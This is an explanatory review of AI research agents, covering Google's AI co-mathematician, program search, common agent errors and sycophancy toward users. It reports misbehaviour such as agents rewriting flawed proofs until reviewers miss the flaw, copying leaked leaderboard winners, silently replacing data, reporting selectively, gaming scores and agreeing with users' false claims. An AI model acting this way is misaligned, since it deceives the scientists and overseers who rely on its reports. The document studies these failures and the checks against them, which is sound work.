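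Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) built the AI co-mathematician on standard Gemini models without extra training. A mathematician first discusses the problem with a coordinator agent, which asks what they want to prove and drafts a list of goals. Once the mathematician approves them, the coordinator opens several workstreams. Each workstream's lead agent can call on other agents to search the literature, write code or attempt a proof.

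Each workstream must produce a written report and is complete only when all of its AI reviewers approve it. If they keep rejecting the report, the coordinator tells the mathematician and can ask for help. Margin notes show where claims came from, and the system records failed attempts. The mathematician can step in at any time while the agents keep working.

Marc Lackenby used it on an open problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running collection of questions in group theory. Mathematicians can define a group by a list of generators and a list of rules that the generators obey. The problem asks whether every finite group has a finite list of rules such that removing any one of them makes the group infinite. One workstream tried to prove this and another tried to disprove it.

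The first proof the system returned had a gap, which an AI reviewer had already flagged. Lackenby thought the proof's strategy was very clever and realised he knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote up a complete proof, showing that the answer to the problem is yes. The agents and Lackenby share the credit, since the agents supplied the strategy and he saw that a rejected proof was worth saving. A system that discarded every proof with a failing score might have lost it.

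But the reviewers can make mistakes, because they are language models too. Zheng and colleagues found that an agent that can't fix a flawed argument sometimes keeps rewriting it until the reviewers no longer detect the flaw. In other cases the agents and reviewers never agree, and the reasoning gets worse with each revision. The system's proofs are informal, so no proof checker catches these errors. Zheng and colleagues suggest adding AlphaProof, a Google system that writes formal proofs, for problems that existing formal mathematics can express.

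The co-mathematician also solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. This was a record in May 2026, though newer models have since passed it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model the co-mathematician is built on, had scored 19%. The system's design can't be credited with the whole gap, because the co-mathematician had no limit on computing, while the standard test sets one.

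### Where program search stops

Program search depends on checking each candidate program quickly. ERA needed 429 attempts to find the step that made its single-cell program perform so well. If each attempt had required a month-long experiment, and the experiments had to run one at a time, the search would have taken almost 36 years.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve also needs a human expert to define a clear measure of success in advance. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve may save them the work of writing the program, but they have to put a lot of effort into designing the test. For some questions, such as whether a theory really explains anything, it isn't clear that anyone could write a useful test.

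Even a well-defined score that is quick to compute can rise without the problem getting closer to a solution. In one of Smith's runs, the practice score kept rising while the score on real data went from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699. Another program had a practice score of 1.02, since bonuses evidently allowed scores above 1, but found no motifs in real data. Repeated rewriting wasn't the only cause, because when Smith picked the program with the highest practice score from a large pool of independent attempts, that program also did badly on real data.

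Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some data out of the search, as Aygün and colleagues did, and choosing the final program by its performance on that data. They also have to prevent the agents from seeing the answers. During Smith's study, a temporary leak let two agents read the leaderboard and submit copies of an earlier winning program. Smith deleted every run from that period.

### Bespoke models with new makers

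Bespoke models could stay in wide use even if people write fewer of them. A finished specialist program usually takes much less computing power to run than a general model, and scientists can inspect it. DALE takes 0.3 seconds and 10 megabytes of memory per dataset, and it gives the same answer every time. Running it uses no tokens, although Smith's project used about 229 million to produce it.

Agents can also modify a model that people have already built. *AutoScientists* (2026) started with Kermut, a bespoke model that predicts the effects of mutations on proteins, and let a team of agents change its code in any way. On the dataset used for development, the team's versions scored 0.838 on average, compared with 0.809 for versions by a single agent that ran the same number of experiments. The study then applied the new recipe unchanged to all 217 datasets in a ProteinGym benchmark. The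 result is still a bespoke protein model, but general language models made the latest changes to its design.

Counting the bespoke models in use therefore can't show how many of them people still design. But people's earlier work is still essential. ERA's best program combined two published methods, Kermut was a strong model before any agent worked on it, and DALE uses well-known techniques for finding and refining motifs.

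None of these programs is on the scale of AlphaFold. Protein structure prediction has a clear score, but an agent searching for a better design would have to train a large neural network to test each serious candidate, so it could test far fewer of them. General models will probably take over writing small programs that run in seconds or minutes well before they design a successor to AlphaFold.

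## The errors research agents make

Program search discards any program that fails its test. Most research has no such test at each step, so an early mistake can survive into the finished paper. Eight kinds of error recur in studies of research agents, from copied ideas at the start of a project to inflated scores at the end. Some come from the base model and others from the scaffold, and the source affects whether a better model will fix them.

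### Ideas that repeat known work

An agent repeats known work when it proposes a method that already exists in published papers and doesn't credit them. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for this in 50 documents written by language models. The documents were 10 papers by the first version of The AI Scientist and 40 proposals from an idea generator running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024.

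In 12 of the 50 documents (24%), the experts found a method that matched one or two earlier papers almost step for step, or that combined a few papers without credit. The earlier papers' authors agreed. Another six documents looked copied, but Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the original authors to confirm it. One proposal, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", described a supposedly new way to estimate a language model's uncertainty about its answers. It followed a 2023 paper piece by piece, but renamed that paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Expert reviewers in an earlier study had read the same proposal and missed the match.

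The experts knew they were looking for copying, which probably made them more likely to see it. They also read no proposals written by people, so it's impossible to say whether 24% is unusually high.

Automatic literature search, the usual check for copied ideas, works badly. The idea generator's own search removed only about 1% of its proposals. To test such searches, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 88.8% of the copies when it was given the original paper, but only 51.3% when it had to find the original through Semantic Scholar. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected none of the 36 copies submitted to it. Finding the source appears to be the hard part, and specialists who suspected copying did it better than any of these tools.

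### Weak baselines and easy tests

A baseline is the existing method that a new one has to beat. If the baseline is weak, a mediocre method looks like progress.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one idea, which came from either a human expert or a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent. The researchers spent 103 hours on average, and other experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. Before the experiments, the AI ideas had scored higher overall, at 5.38 out of 10 compared with 4.60 for the human ideas. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored 3.41 and the human ideas 3.97. That final gap could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

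Reviewers noticed weak baselines only when they could read the experiments. One complained that the paper on an AI idea, "Contrastive Semantic Pivot Prompting", compared it with only the simplest alternatives although well-known benchmarks were available. Si and colleagues don't say how often this happened. People ran these experiments and could change the baselines, so they may be partly to blame.

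A related error, for which there are better figures, is choosing an easy benchmark. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, invented a task that no model could have met in training. A program receives a row of coloured shapes and has to work out the hidden rule that decides whether the row is acceptable. They made 20 versions of the task at five levels of difficulty and asked two open-source systems to choose four for their experiments. The systems were The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, a research assistant that lets people step in at any stage.

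When The AI Scientist could see the best existing score on each benchmark version, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest level. Without those scores, the share was 18.0%, close to the 20% of an even spread. This looks like cherry-picking, although a high existing score also leaves a new method less room for improvement. Agent Laboratory took the first four versions on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice, however the list was ordered. Neither system had a good scientific reason for its choice. A person can prevent both errors by choosing the benchmarks and the strongest known baseline before the agent starts.

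### Leaks, metrics and selective reporting

Machine learning researchers train a model on one set of data and judge it on a separate test set. Data leakage happens when information from the test set gets into training, so the score no longer predicts how the model will do on new cases.

Luo and colleagues tested two systems for data leakage. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so an honest method could score no more than about 80% or 70%. They found no leakage in 40 runs, 20 for each system. But The AI Scientist reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its runs, because it had used a small part of the data or made up its own. The two systems did this in seven of the 40 runs, and the finished papers sometimes didn't mention it.

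People make leakage errors too, including with bespoke scientific models. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of leakage that covered 294 papers in 17 fields. The surest check is to read the code that splits the data. A known ceiling on performance, such as the one Luo and colleagues created by flipping labels, provides another easy check, because a score above it suggests leakage.

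A wrong metric is one that doesn't measure what the study set out to measure. Luo and colleagues offered the systems two equally valid scores for the shapes task. One gave more weight to rows with many different shapes, and the other to rows with many colours. When the instructions listed the shape score first, Agent Laboratory reported only that score in all 20 runs. The shape score was the less favourable of the two in half of those runs, so the system was following the order of the list rather than picking the better result. The AI Scientist reported neither score in 16 of 40 runs and instead used measures such as its training loss. If ordinary software computes a metric that a person chose in advance, the agent can't substitute another.

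Selective reporting is more serious because it can mislead readers even when every number is accurate. Suppose an agent tries 20 methods, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each on its own 1,000 examples. Luck will typically move each score by about 1.4 percentage points, and the best of the 20 scores will be nearly 73% on average. If the agent reports only that score, the method will appear almost three points better than it is.

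To test whether the systems choose experiments by their test scores, Luo and colleagues assembled sets of five finished experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the order of the test scores and left the other scores unchanged. Validation data exist for choosing between experiments, so the reversal shouldn't have affected the choice. The AI Scientist never chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores before the reversal, but chose it in 49.0% of 200 trials afterwards, when it had the best test score. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

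The scaffold shouldn't have shown test scores to the part of the system that chooses between experiments, even though a careful person might also distrust an experiment that did well in training and terribly on the test. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily correct this, but a developer could by hiding the test scores until the choice is final. Publishing every run would let readers see how many attempts came before the selected one.

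### Invented citations and results

Research agents can invent citations to papers that don't exist and results that no experiment produced. The best figures on invented citations come from published papers, most of which were presumably written by people with a chatbot's help, so the figures are only indirect evidence about agents.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked the computing education literature and found one 2025 paper with seven invented references. At the field's SIGCSE technical symposium, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three leading language-processing conferences over two years. Half of those papers came from the latest conference, EMNLP 2025. A study in The Lancet, described in *Detecting Hallucinated and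 Suspicious Citations* (2026), found a similar trend in biomedical papers, with one in 2,828 containing an invented reference in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026.

The growing number of authors who use models could alone explain the tenfold rise, so it doesn't show that models invent references more often than they did. Access to search probably makes invented references much less common, since Gupta and Pruthi cite a 2024 finding that 78% to 90% of the papers named by models without search didn't exist.

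Software can catch most invented references by looking up each title and its authors in a database. Few of the people who screen papers seem to do this. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that 78.8% of non-existent citations get past the moderators of the preprint server arXiv, whose job doesn't include auditing reference lists. It also warns that invented references are spreading into bibliographic databases, which would make the lookup less reliable. Citations of real papers that don't support the claim are harder to catch, because somebody has to read the cited paper.

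The way to check results is to rerun the analysis from the raw data, as Kosmos's evaluators did. In the seven runs where Luo and colleagues' systems replaced or cut the data, the numbers were real but came from a different experiment than the instructions asked for. A paper that left this out would mislead readers just as badly as one with an invented number.

### Conclusions that ignore the evidence

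An agent can also run the right experiment, record the result correctly and then ignore it. Biomni made a similar error when it reported that people's core temperature had risen by up to 15 °C after meals. Agents can also ignore a result when they give in to a user's mistaken belief.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this error. It covers more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks in eight scientific domains. Some tasks, such as simulating a molten material, had a known procedure. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses. In one, the agent had to identify the metal ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents and watching for colours and solids. The solution could run out, so the agent couldn't try everything.

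They then labelled the steps in a sample of the agents' written records as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and mapped how the steps depended on one another:

| Pattern | Share of records |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| It gathered evidence and didn't use it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| It revised a belief after a result contradicted it | 26% |
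| It used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling, although it was also one of the three models tested. This is probably a minor problem, because it agreed with human experts on 95.7% of labels in a sample of 25 records. The 68% is harder to interpret. Agents ignored evidence most often (82%) in the tasks with a known procedure, which they generally did well, so ignoring it must often have been harmless. The 60% in the hypothesis tasks is more worrying, because the agents did badly there. In the ion task and another on identifying molecules, agents had a less than 5% chance of succeeding on every one of four to six attempts at the same problem.

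Ríos-García and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the base model from that of the scaffold. They measured each model's knowledge and reasoning in each domain with short questions, then used those measurements, along with the task and the scaffold, to predict which runs would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the prediction could explain, the task and its scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds won't repair these failures and that developers need to train models for good reasoning as well as right answers.

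That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The study compared only two scaffolds, both plain loops. In one, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as a single text, and in the other it sends the calls in a structured format. Unsurprisingly, this difference in format had little effect. Neither scaffold had a tree search or an independent verifier, so the 1.5% figure is weak evidence about scaffolds with either.

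In another, more persuasive experiment, the researchers started agents partway through a project by giving them steps from an earlier successful run. On tasks with a known procedure, one or two good steps raised the success rate. On harder tasks, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. The early steps evidently didn't teach them how to weigh the evidence that came next.

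No simple program catches this error, because the final answer may be right by luck. A useful check is to make the agent state beforehand which result would prove it wrong, then have a person or a separate program compare that statement with the complete log.

### Exploiting the score

An agent exploits its score when it raises the score without doing the work the score is meant to measure. The clearest measurement of how often this happens is still from Anthropic's alignment study, where the researchers recognised such cheating in 2.4% of attempts. That figure excludes any cheating they missed.

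Exploitation doesn't require an intention to cheat, because training or search will find whatever raises the score. Bisht and colleagues cite a study in which models earned top marks on questions about chest X-rays without receiving the X-rays. Presumably the wording of the questions gave away the answers. Researchers can detect this by removing the information that ought to matter and checking whether the score falls. Held-out data and hidden answers also help, as they do in program search.

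Reviews are also a kind of score that can be gamed. Some human researchers have tried to get good reviews from language models by hiding messages in their papers. Luo and colleagues point out that research agents could do the same, but they didn't test whether agents do.

### What an outsider can check

Many of these errors don't show in the finished paper. Luo and colleagues had a Gemini model look for four of them. They tested it on 200 projects per error, half of which contained the error, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

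| Error | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with the paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Wrong metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |

Given only the paper, the model did no better than guessing. Access to the logs and code helped a lot, but the model still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If ten papers in a hundred had errors, it would correctly flag about eight of them and wrongly flag 27 others. Its flags could help an editor decide where to look, but they are too often wrong to justify rejecting a paper.

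Outsiders often can't get the logs anyway. Ding and colleagues read the full papers on 24 runnable research systems and recorded what each had made public:

| What the system's developers disclose | Share of 24 systems |
|---|---|
| Code | 83% |
| Instructions given to the model | 71% |
| How they selected the results | 67% |
| Random seeds or execution records | 38% |
| Any method of checking novelty | 38% |

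Reviewers can see what an agent could have done from its published code, but they need its execution records to see what it did. Only nine of the 24 systems provide those records or the random seeds, and Ding and colleagues didn't test whether any of the released code still runs.

They warn that some of these numbers depend on judgement. A second person recoded ten of the systems and agreed with the first on 90% of the labels for released materials, but on only 60% for novelty checks, 60% for selection of results and 50% for how autonomous each system was. The second coder had read only the abstracts, which rarely mention such details, so the test may make the coding look less reliable than it is. Still, the figures for code and records are much more reliable than the 38% for novelty checks.

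The least reliable label matters for another of their findings. They counted nine systems that feed the results of one step into the next. Only one, CAMEO, used an outside check (a physical measurement) to decide what to try next. CAMEO is a materials system from 2020 that doesn't use a language model.

### How small errors add up

A project with many steps can fail often even if each step is reliable. Suppose each step has an error rate e, and a checker finds and repairs a share c of the errors. The chance that all n steps end up correct is:

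P = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

If a research agent takes ten steps with a 5% error rate and no checker, the probability that every step is correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If a checker finds and repairs 80% of the errors, only 1% of the steps remain wrong, and the probability rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent, that the checker is equally likely to catch any error, and that it never spoils a correct step. In practice, errors tend to cluster in hard projects. Because of this clustering, more than 60% of runs might be free of errors, but the hard projects would fail repeatedly, as the ion task did.

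Clustering is a bigger problem for the checker. A checker that runs on the same model as the agent will probably miss the mistakes the agent missed. If it catches 80% of errors on average, it might catch only 40% on a hard project, and P would then be 74%. The agents in Google's AI co-mathematician sometimes rewrote a flawed proof until the AI reviewers no longer detected the flaw. A software test or a measurement doesn't share the model's blind spots, but it covers only what someone designed it to cover.

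### Are agents built for discovery?

Bisht and colleagues argue that current agents can't carry out a whole discovery in the natural sciences on their own, and that more checking and bigger models won't be enough to change that. They give four reasons, all related to how developers train and use agents. They accept that agents are useful assistants, and they exclude mathematics, where a proof checker can give a quick answer. Two of the five authors also worked on Ríos-García and colleagues' study, which the paper cites repeatedly, so the two papers aren't independent.

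Bisht and colleagues think that AI pulls science towards questions with plenty of data and a number to optimise. They call this the McNamara fallacy, the habit of treating whatever is easy to measure as all that matters. They cite a study of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics shrank by 4.63%. The best reply is that people made those choices and can keep choosing the question while an agent does the rest. This is a sensible way to work, but an agent used this way isn't fully autonomous.

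Bisht and colleagues also argue that models learn from a biased record, because papers leave out failed experiments and the practical knowledge that chemists pick up at the bench. But laboratories can collect much of what is missing. Bisht and colleagues themselves cite a 2016 model trained on unpublished failed reactions, which chose conditions for making new materials better than experienced chemists did. An automated laboratory can record every failure as it happens. Collecting more data seems a strong answer for failed experiments but a weaker one for bench skills, which are hard to write down.

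Their third reason is a lack of variety. Developers adjust models to give answers that people prefer, and this may push every model towards the same familiar ideas. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four companies to propose hypotheses that would extend 102 published papers. On the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas by their measure, compared with only 3.6 for ten hypotheses from ten different models.

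The experiment compared the models only with one another, so it does not show whether scientists who read the same paper would also suggest the same obvious next steps. Gupta and Pruthi compared AI proposals with human papers on the same topics and found that the AI titles were on average 76% as spread out, by a measure of similarity in meaning. That supports the worry about variety, although neither study establishes that preference training is the cause.

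The last reason is that most benchmarks ask for a single answer, and few systems learn from physical experiments. Bisht and colleagues point to GNoME, a bespoke DeepMind model that predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. Other laboratories had made 736 of them by the time of publication, but that isn't a success rate, since nobody had tried to make most of the others. Bisht and colleagues say current agents have no mechanism for using physical results to revise the computational models behind their predictions. However, GPT-5 at Ginkgo and FutureHouse's Robin both used laboratory data to decide what to try next, so at least part of this feedback exists. In both cases, people had chosen the goal and a measurement that was fairly easy to interpret.

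These reasons make a good case against letting today's agents work on a scientific problem unsupervised. But they don't show that the obstacles are inherent, because the proposed remedies are mostly ordinary engineering. For example, Bisht and colleagues want agents to register each hypothesis in a public database before testing it. A few lines of code could do this, and it would expose selective reporting.

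### Newer models and science-only models

Almost no studies have repeated the same test on successive generations of agents, so the evidence of progress is patchy. But technical failures have clearly become rarer. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' 2026 study got past almost every broken program they encountered, and the best agents in Ríos-García and colleagues' study scored nearly full marks on guided routine tasks.

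Agents show no comparable sign of progress in how they treat evidence. Ríos-García and colleagues tested three models dating from August 2024 to September 2025. The stronger ones gathered more evidence and proposed more hypotheses, but connected the two in much the same way as the weaker ones. The study did not cover the frontier models of 2026, which may do better. The only good estimate of how often agents copy ideas comes from 2024 models. Any model, however good, could still report results selectively if the scaffold lets it see the test scores.

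A model trained only on science would share most of these problems. Leakage, selective reporting and exploiting the score depend largely on who can see the test data and what the system rewards. Galactica, which learned mostly from papers, still invented references. A science-only model would also learn from a literature that leaves out failed experiments, and have less other text to make up for the gap. It might avoid the narrowing of ideas that Bisht and colleagues blame on preference training, but only if its developers skipped that stage, which they could also do with a general model.

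## Why research assistants model the people they work with

An agent that never leaks test data or invents a citation can still waste a week solving the wrong problem, because scientists rarely write down everything they want. Someone who asks for ideas about treating liver fibrosis might be planning a clinical trial or a basic biology project. They may not think to mention that their laboratory can't work with animals, or that they tried the three obvious drugs last year. A close colleague would already know this, but an assistant has to work it out. A user model is the assistant's picture of a person's goals, knowledge and preferences.

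An assistant can develop a model of its users even if its developers only wanted better answers. Assistants that correctly fill the gaps in a request give more useful answers, people rate those answers more highly, and developers train the next version on the ratings. Training therefore tends to favor systems that guess well about people.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that language models struggle to write research plans that meet every constraint and implicit requirement. Reinforcement learning, with a model grading its own plans, produced relative improvements of 12% to 22%. Many unstated requirements, such as a proper control group, are the same for everyone in a field, so these improvements don't show that the model learned anything about individual scientists.

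### Inferring a goal from a request

Bayes' rule describes how an ideal assistant would work out what someone wants:

P(goal | request) ∝ P(request | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely the goal was before the person wrote anything. P(request | goal) is how likely a person with that goal would be to use those words. The assistant multiplies the two for each possible goal, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

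Suppose the fibrosis request fits "find a new mechanism" with a likelihood of 0.2 and "find an approved drug to reuse" with a likelihood of 0.6. If both goals were equally likely at the start, the products are 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The second goal therefore has a probability of 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

Suppose the assistant remembers that nine in ten of this scientist's past projects were about mechanisms. The products become 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for mechanisms and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for drug reuse, so the probability of drug reuse falls to 0.25. The assistant now interprets the same words in the opposite way because of what it knows about the person. This is why giving an assistant a memory is useful, but it is also risky, because this might be the one project in ten where the scientist does want a drug.

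Language models don't necessarily calculate anything like this. The rule is still useful for deciding when to ask a question instead of guessing. If p is the probability of the best guess, L is the time a wrong guess would waste and c is the time a question takes, then asking is worth it when:

(1 − p) × L > c

If an assistant has a 75% chance of guessing correctly what a researcher wants, guessing on a 20-hour task wastes five hours on average, so it is worth taking ten minutes to ask. On a two-minute literature search, guessing wastes only 30 seconds on average, so the assistant should run the search without asking.

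This calculation assumes that the scientist can give a clear answer, but often they can't yet. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* used an assistant that turned a plain description into a specification for an AI-guided search, and they treated the first version of the specification as disposable. One participant found it easier to look at what the assistant had guessed and correct it. The experts could test each version quickly before committing to a full experiment, which kept L small. A wrong guess therefore did little harm, and it helped them work out what they wanted.

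### Where a user model comes from

An assistant can model the person it works with using four sources: what it infers during a conversation, the human text in its pretraining data, training on human preferences, and memory or profiles stored between conversations.

Most of the evidence that models infer things about users during a conversation comes from probes, small classifiers that predict something about the user from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), users introduced themselves to a model, and probes identified their demographic group with accuracy that reached 100% within the first half of the model's layers.

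A probe can score well just by detecting patterns in the user's wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined a 2024 study whose probes had read age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a Llama model with accuracies of 0.91 to 0.98. A simple classifier that saw only the words and letter sequences in the user's messages scored in the same range. The probes' accuracy therefore can't establish that the Llama model had a model of the user, though it doesn't rule one out.

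A better test is to change the supposed user model and see whether the answers change. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, did this with three small general models. They showed each model real conversations and adversarial prompts, then asked it multiple-choice questions about the user, such as their income level or how much they trust AI. Next they compressed the model's internal state h into a list of 128 numbers, v, and added it to the internal state s of a second copy that had never seen the conversation:

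v = Ah
s′ = s + Bv

Holmov and colleagues trained only A and B, until the second copy's answers about the user matched the first copy's as closely as possible. The list v then has to carry whatever the model inferred about the person. Editing v switched the Llama model's answers to a chosen value 78% of the time, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size, but it also changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time. Changing the model's belief about a user's intentions also made it more or less likely to refuse the same request.

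They also found that probes trained on artificial introductions, in which users state or hint at an attribute, did poorly on real conversations. These probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 out of 1 on similar sentences but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7. All the probes were tested on predicting what the model believed about people, so the scores don't show whether those beliefs were correct.

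The contribution of pretraining is harder to isolate. A model can better predict the next word of a letter or a forum post if it can tell whether the writer is a student or a specialist, so pretraining should reward some inference about people. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), users shared one fact about themselves, such as a habit of lifting heavy weights, and then asked for a Wikipedia-style information box. The box has fields such as gender and religion, so the model had to state its guesses, which presumably reflect associations in human text.

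Holmov and colleagues also found that their three models represent users in similar ways. When they transferred a user vector from one model to another after a simple rotation, the second model adopted the first one's belief in 53% to 54% of the cases where the two had disagreed, compared with 30% for a random rotation. Shared training text could explain this similarity, but all three models had also received instruction training, so the result doesn't show which stage was responsible.

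Training on human preferences teaches a model what people like to hear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) measured how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers. In two large datasets, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points. In a third, which sampled people across five countries to study diverse values, the gap was only 1.5 points.

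Much of this preference was sensible, since people liked agreement when the user was right. The preference is worrying when the user was wrong, and there the results differ between datasets. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and −2.3 points in the third dataset. Whether preference training teaches flattery therefore depends on whom developers ask and how they phrase the question.

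Stored memory is the most visible source because a person can often read it. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes a research agent for robot navigation that consults a graph of one researcher's "research taste". The graph covers what the researcher considers a good question, a sufficient answer or a real generalisation, and leaves out matters of convenience such as a favourite text editor. Its makers started with twelve statements of the researcher's convictions and expanded the graph through interviews.

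One entry in the graph of a researcher's convictions is that the research is about finding a reliable route to a general skill that uses as few resources as possible. An agent with that entry could reject a resource-intensive method without interrupting anyone, and the researcher could correct the entry if it were wrong. But an agent that relies on such a graph will probably also favour ideas that share the researcher's blind spots.

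### Co-Scientist and the AI co-mathematician

The user models in Co-Scientist and the AI co-mathematician are mostly records of a project. Co-Scientist can build its record without guessing the scientist's age or income. The record starts with criteria drawn from the scientist's goal, and the scientist can then add ideas, review the system's ideas or discuss the research in a chat.

Feedback of this kind makes the output more useful to the scientist but harder to interpret as evidence about the system. If an expert keeps praising one type of drug and the final list is full of such drugs, the expert may deserve most of the credit. It therefore mattered that Google's team withheld expert feedback during the search that found KIRA6. Google DeepMind also makes users responsible for any decisions based on the output, so users have good reason to check the criteria before a long run.

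The AI co-mathematician puts more effort into working out the user's intent at the start. Zheng and colleagues describe a session on the moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. The user uploaded a paper and proposed looking for upper bounds on the variants it discussed. The coordinator agent replied that two variants were still open and asked whether to work on one or both. It also asked whether the aim was to show that a known lower bound was the best possible or to find any new, rigorous upper bound.

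Those are good questions by the rule above, because the agents may work for many hours afterward. The user then had the coordinator reword its goals before approving them.

The mathematicians who did well with the system often supplied much of this context themselves. Gergely Bérczi uploaded a note with the background to his conjectures, the known methods and suggestions from earlier experiments. Semon Rezchikov discussed his problem with the coordinator until they agreed on a precise definition of the task. Marc Lackenby, who solved the group theory problem with it, thinks it works best for users who know the area. Other early users found it less effective, but Zheng and colleagues don't say how many.

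Its record score on FrontierMath gives no evidence about how well it understands people, because the developers skipped the opening conversation for that test and fixed the goal as "solve the problem". Zheng and colleagues argue that evaluations should also measure collaboration, and they know of no benchmarks for these wider skills in professional mathematics.

*Position* (2026), a review of how AI scientist systems work with people, classifies feedback in ways that such a benchmark could use. It groups feedback by type (ratings, guidance or direct corrections), scope (a whole result or one step) and timing (before, during or after the work). A benchmark could give two systems the same correction halfway through a project and compare how much of their later work reflects it.

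### Agreeing with a mistaken hypothesis

A user model contains what a person believes as well as what they want. This becomes a problem when an assistant treats the person's belief as evidence that something is true, which is usually called sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets out three conditions for it: the user expresses a belief, preference or view of themselves, the model moves towards it, and the answer becomes less accurate, less independent or less willing to correct the user.

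Suppose a biologist says that a mutant yeast strain grows slowly because a toxin builds up inside it. The assistant can use that belief to choose its vocabulary and plan a test of the toxin explanation without flattering the biologist. It would be flattery to drop a test of a rival explanation because the biologist seems committed to the toxin one.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes agreeing with a user's false claim from praising the user excessively. If a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, a model can agree without complimenting them, or give the right answer and add a compliment. In research, agreeing with a false claim is usually worse, since a scientist can ignore a compliment but may spend months on a bad hypothesis.

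But changing an answer after an objection isn't always flattery. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a test in which the scientific evidence stays the same, but a user tells the model that a teaching assistant has found something wrong with their results, without saying what or where. The test records whether the model changes its verdict, changes where it locates the supposed fault, or asks what the teaching assistant saw.

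A teaching assistant's objection to an analysis is weak evidence of a mistake, and Bayes' rule shows how much it should count. Suppose 10% of such analyses contain a mistake, and the teaching assistant objects to 60% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones. Then 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 of all analyses are faulty and draw an objection, while 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 are sound and draw one, so an objection raises the chance of a mistake from 10% to 25%. A good research assistant would recheck the analysis and ask for details, but wouldn't declare it wrong. As the title of *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) suggests, a model may also change its answer because it was unsure of the first one. Studies that count every change of answer as sycophancy will therefore overstate how common sycophancy is.

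Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid this by labelling each user's claim in advance and counting only agreement with claims that the model should have challenged. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented people, with different material placed before each message:

| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
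| The profile, then a long conversation in the same persona | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding | +2.42 |
| A long conversation with personal content, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A profile of somebody else | little change |
| A long conversation about science, mathematics and coding, no profile | −1.45 |

The control with somebody else's profile shows that a profile has to match the person to cause the effect. A matching profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so a developer can avoid much of the problem by choosing a different base model.

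The user's manner was more strongly associated with agreement than the profile was. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it. If this carries over to research, assistants will be least likely to challenge the scientists who most need it.

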